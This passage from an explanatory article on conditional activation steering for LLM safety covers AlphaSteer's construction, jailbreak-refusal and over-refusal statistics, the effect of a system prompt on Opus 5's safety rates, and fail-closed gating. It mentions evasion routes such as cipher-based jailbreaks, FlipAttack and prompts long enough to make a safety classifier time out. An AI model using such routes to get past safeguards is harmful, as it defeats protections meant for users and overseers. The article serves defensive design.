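The directions that satisfy this condition form the null space of the harmless activations. They are the eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^T$ with an eigenvalue of zero, and harmless activations have no component along them. Real activations usually have some component along every direction, so the team treated the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero. The steering on harmless prompts is therefore very small but not zero.

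The second matrix comes from a regression on 2,000 harmful prompts, whose activations form $H_m$:

$$\min_{\tilde{\Delta}}\ \|\tilde{\Delta}PH_m - R\| + \alpha\|\tilde{\Delta}P\|$$

Every column of $R$ is the same refusal vector $r$. The second term penalizes large values in the transformation to prevent overfitting, with weight $\alpha$. The problem has an exact solution, and the procedure took 90 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B.

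Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on seven kinds of jailbreak kept out of training. The table gives the average share of attacks the model refused, the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered, and its score on 100 GSM8K problems.

| | Attacks refused | XSTest answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: no steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
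| Qwen2.5-7B: refusal vector always on | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B: no steering | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B: CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B: refusal vector always on | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B: AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

With AlphaSteer, models refused almost as many attacks as with the constant refusal vector, but with little of the damage. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its general ability. It refused only 63% of attacks that hid the request in a cipher, but without steering it refused none of them.

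The construction removes the explicit decision but still depends on which data the developer selects. In the two-dimensional example, a new kind of harmless prompt with activation (4, 2) would receive the full refusal vector, because no activations in the harmless collection pointed in that direction. The developer has in effect defined "harmless" by choosing 14,000 prompts and a cutoff for the eigenvalues.

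Sheng and colleagues tested this dependence by rebuilding the transformation without the mathematics problems in the original collection. GSM8K scores barely changed on Llama and Gemma and fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen. The remaining harmless prompts still covered an average of 92% of the squared length of the mathematics activations, compared with 97% before. AlphaSteer therefore handled one missing subject far better than CAST did. The result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a subject or language whose activations overlap less with the collection.

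The strength setting can also behave like a threshold, even though the formula changes smoothly. On one version of FlipAttack, Llama refused 2% of attacks with $\lambda$ at 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that DSAS, which scales steering by a probe's output, achieved better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models. The comparison comes from a competitor to AlphaSteer, but DSAS also has the practical advantage of producing one steering strength per token, so a developer can see which tokens caused the intervention. With AlphaSteer, the nearest equivalent to a trigger rate is the size of the steering vector, which a team could record separately for harmless and harmful inputs.

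### A minimum safeguard that is always on

A missed activation matters less if the model is fairly safe without the conditional safeguard. In the earlier example, with 90% recall, raising the unprotected model's safe-response rate from 40% to 60% would raise the overall rate from 93.1% to 95.1%. Raising the gate's recall to 93.4% would have about the same effect. Safety training protects every request in this way, and safety instructions placed before every conversation can too.

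Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 and earlier models give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks. The company tested the models through the API without a system prompt, and with its Claude app's system prompt, which includes safety instructions. It left out the real-time classifiers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model helped with and the share of sensitive but harmless requests that it refused.

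| Model | Helped with harm: no prompt | With prompt | Refused harmless: no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

With the prompt, harmful help fell by at least half for every model, while over-refusal rose but stayed below 2%. The prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the app results for Opus 5 came only from runs where the model reasoned before answering, while the API results also included runs without reasoning.

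Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 50,000 that are harmless but sensitive. At Opus 5's rates, the prompt would prevent about 22 harmful responses and cause 190 extra refusals, or roughly nine for each harmful response prevented. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the harm is fairly serious.

A stronger constant safeguard can have far worse side effects, as the always-on refusal vector did on Gemma-2-9B. Developers should therefore keep the constant safeguard mild and use the disruptive intervention only on cases that the selector flags.

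The two layers may still fail on the same requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5's remaining failures often involved role play, fiction or a supposed mock-up. If these framings also mislead the classifier, the constant safeguard will be weakest on the requests the classifier misses.

### When the selector is unsure or unavailable

A system also needs a rule for when the selector gives no clear answer, or gives none because it crashed or timed out. If calibration finds no threshold that meets the limit, Uddin and Bauer's router sends nothing to the cheap model. The equivalent for a safety gate is to apply protection when the score is missing. Otherwise an attacker could get past the gate by sending a prompt long enough to make it time out.

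This caution makes the system less available. If a classifier is down for one hour in a 30-day month, refusing everything during that hour affects about 0.14% of traffic, assuming traffic is steady. That is nearly three times the 0.05% that Anthropic's staged system flagged for refusal. A restricted service, such as general information without detailed instructions, would be less disruptive than refusing everything. When the classifier works but gives a middling score, the system can run a second classifier or ask the user a clarifying question before it restricts anything.

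The cautious branch should also depend on the type of danger. Switching to a weaker model suits a possible weapons request. For a possible prompt injection, it would be safer to pause the agent before it sends data or changes a file, although someone then has to approve the action.

An MoE router cannot pause in this way. Developers can instead make its choices more consistent, as RASA's route-consistency loss does, or train a shared expert that runs on every token.
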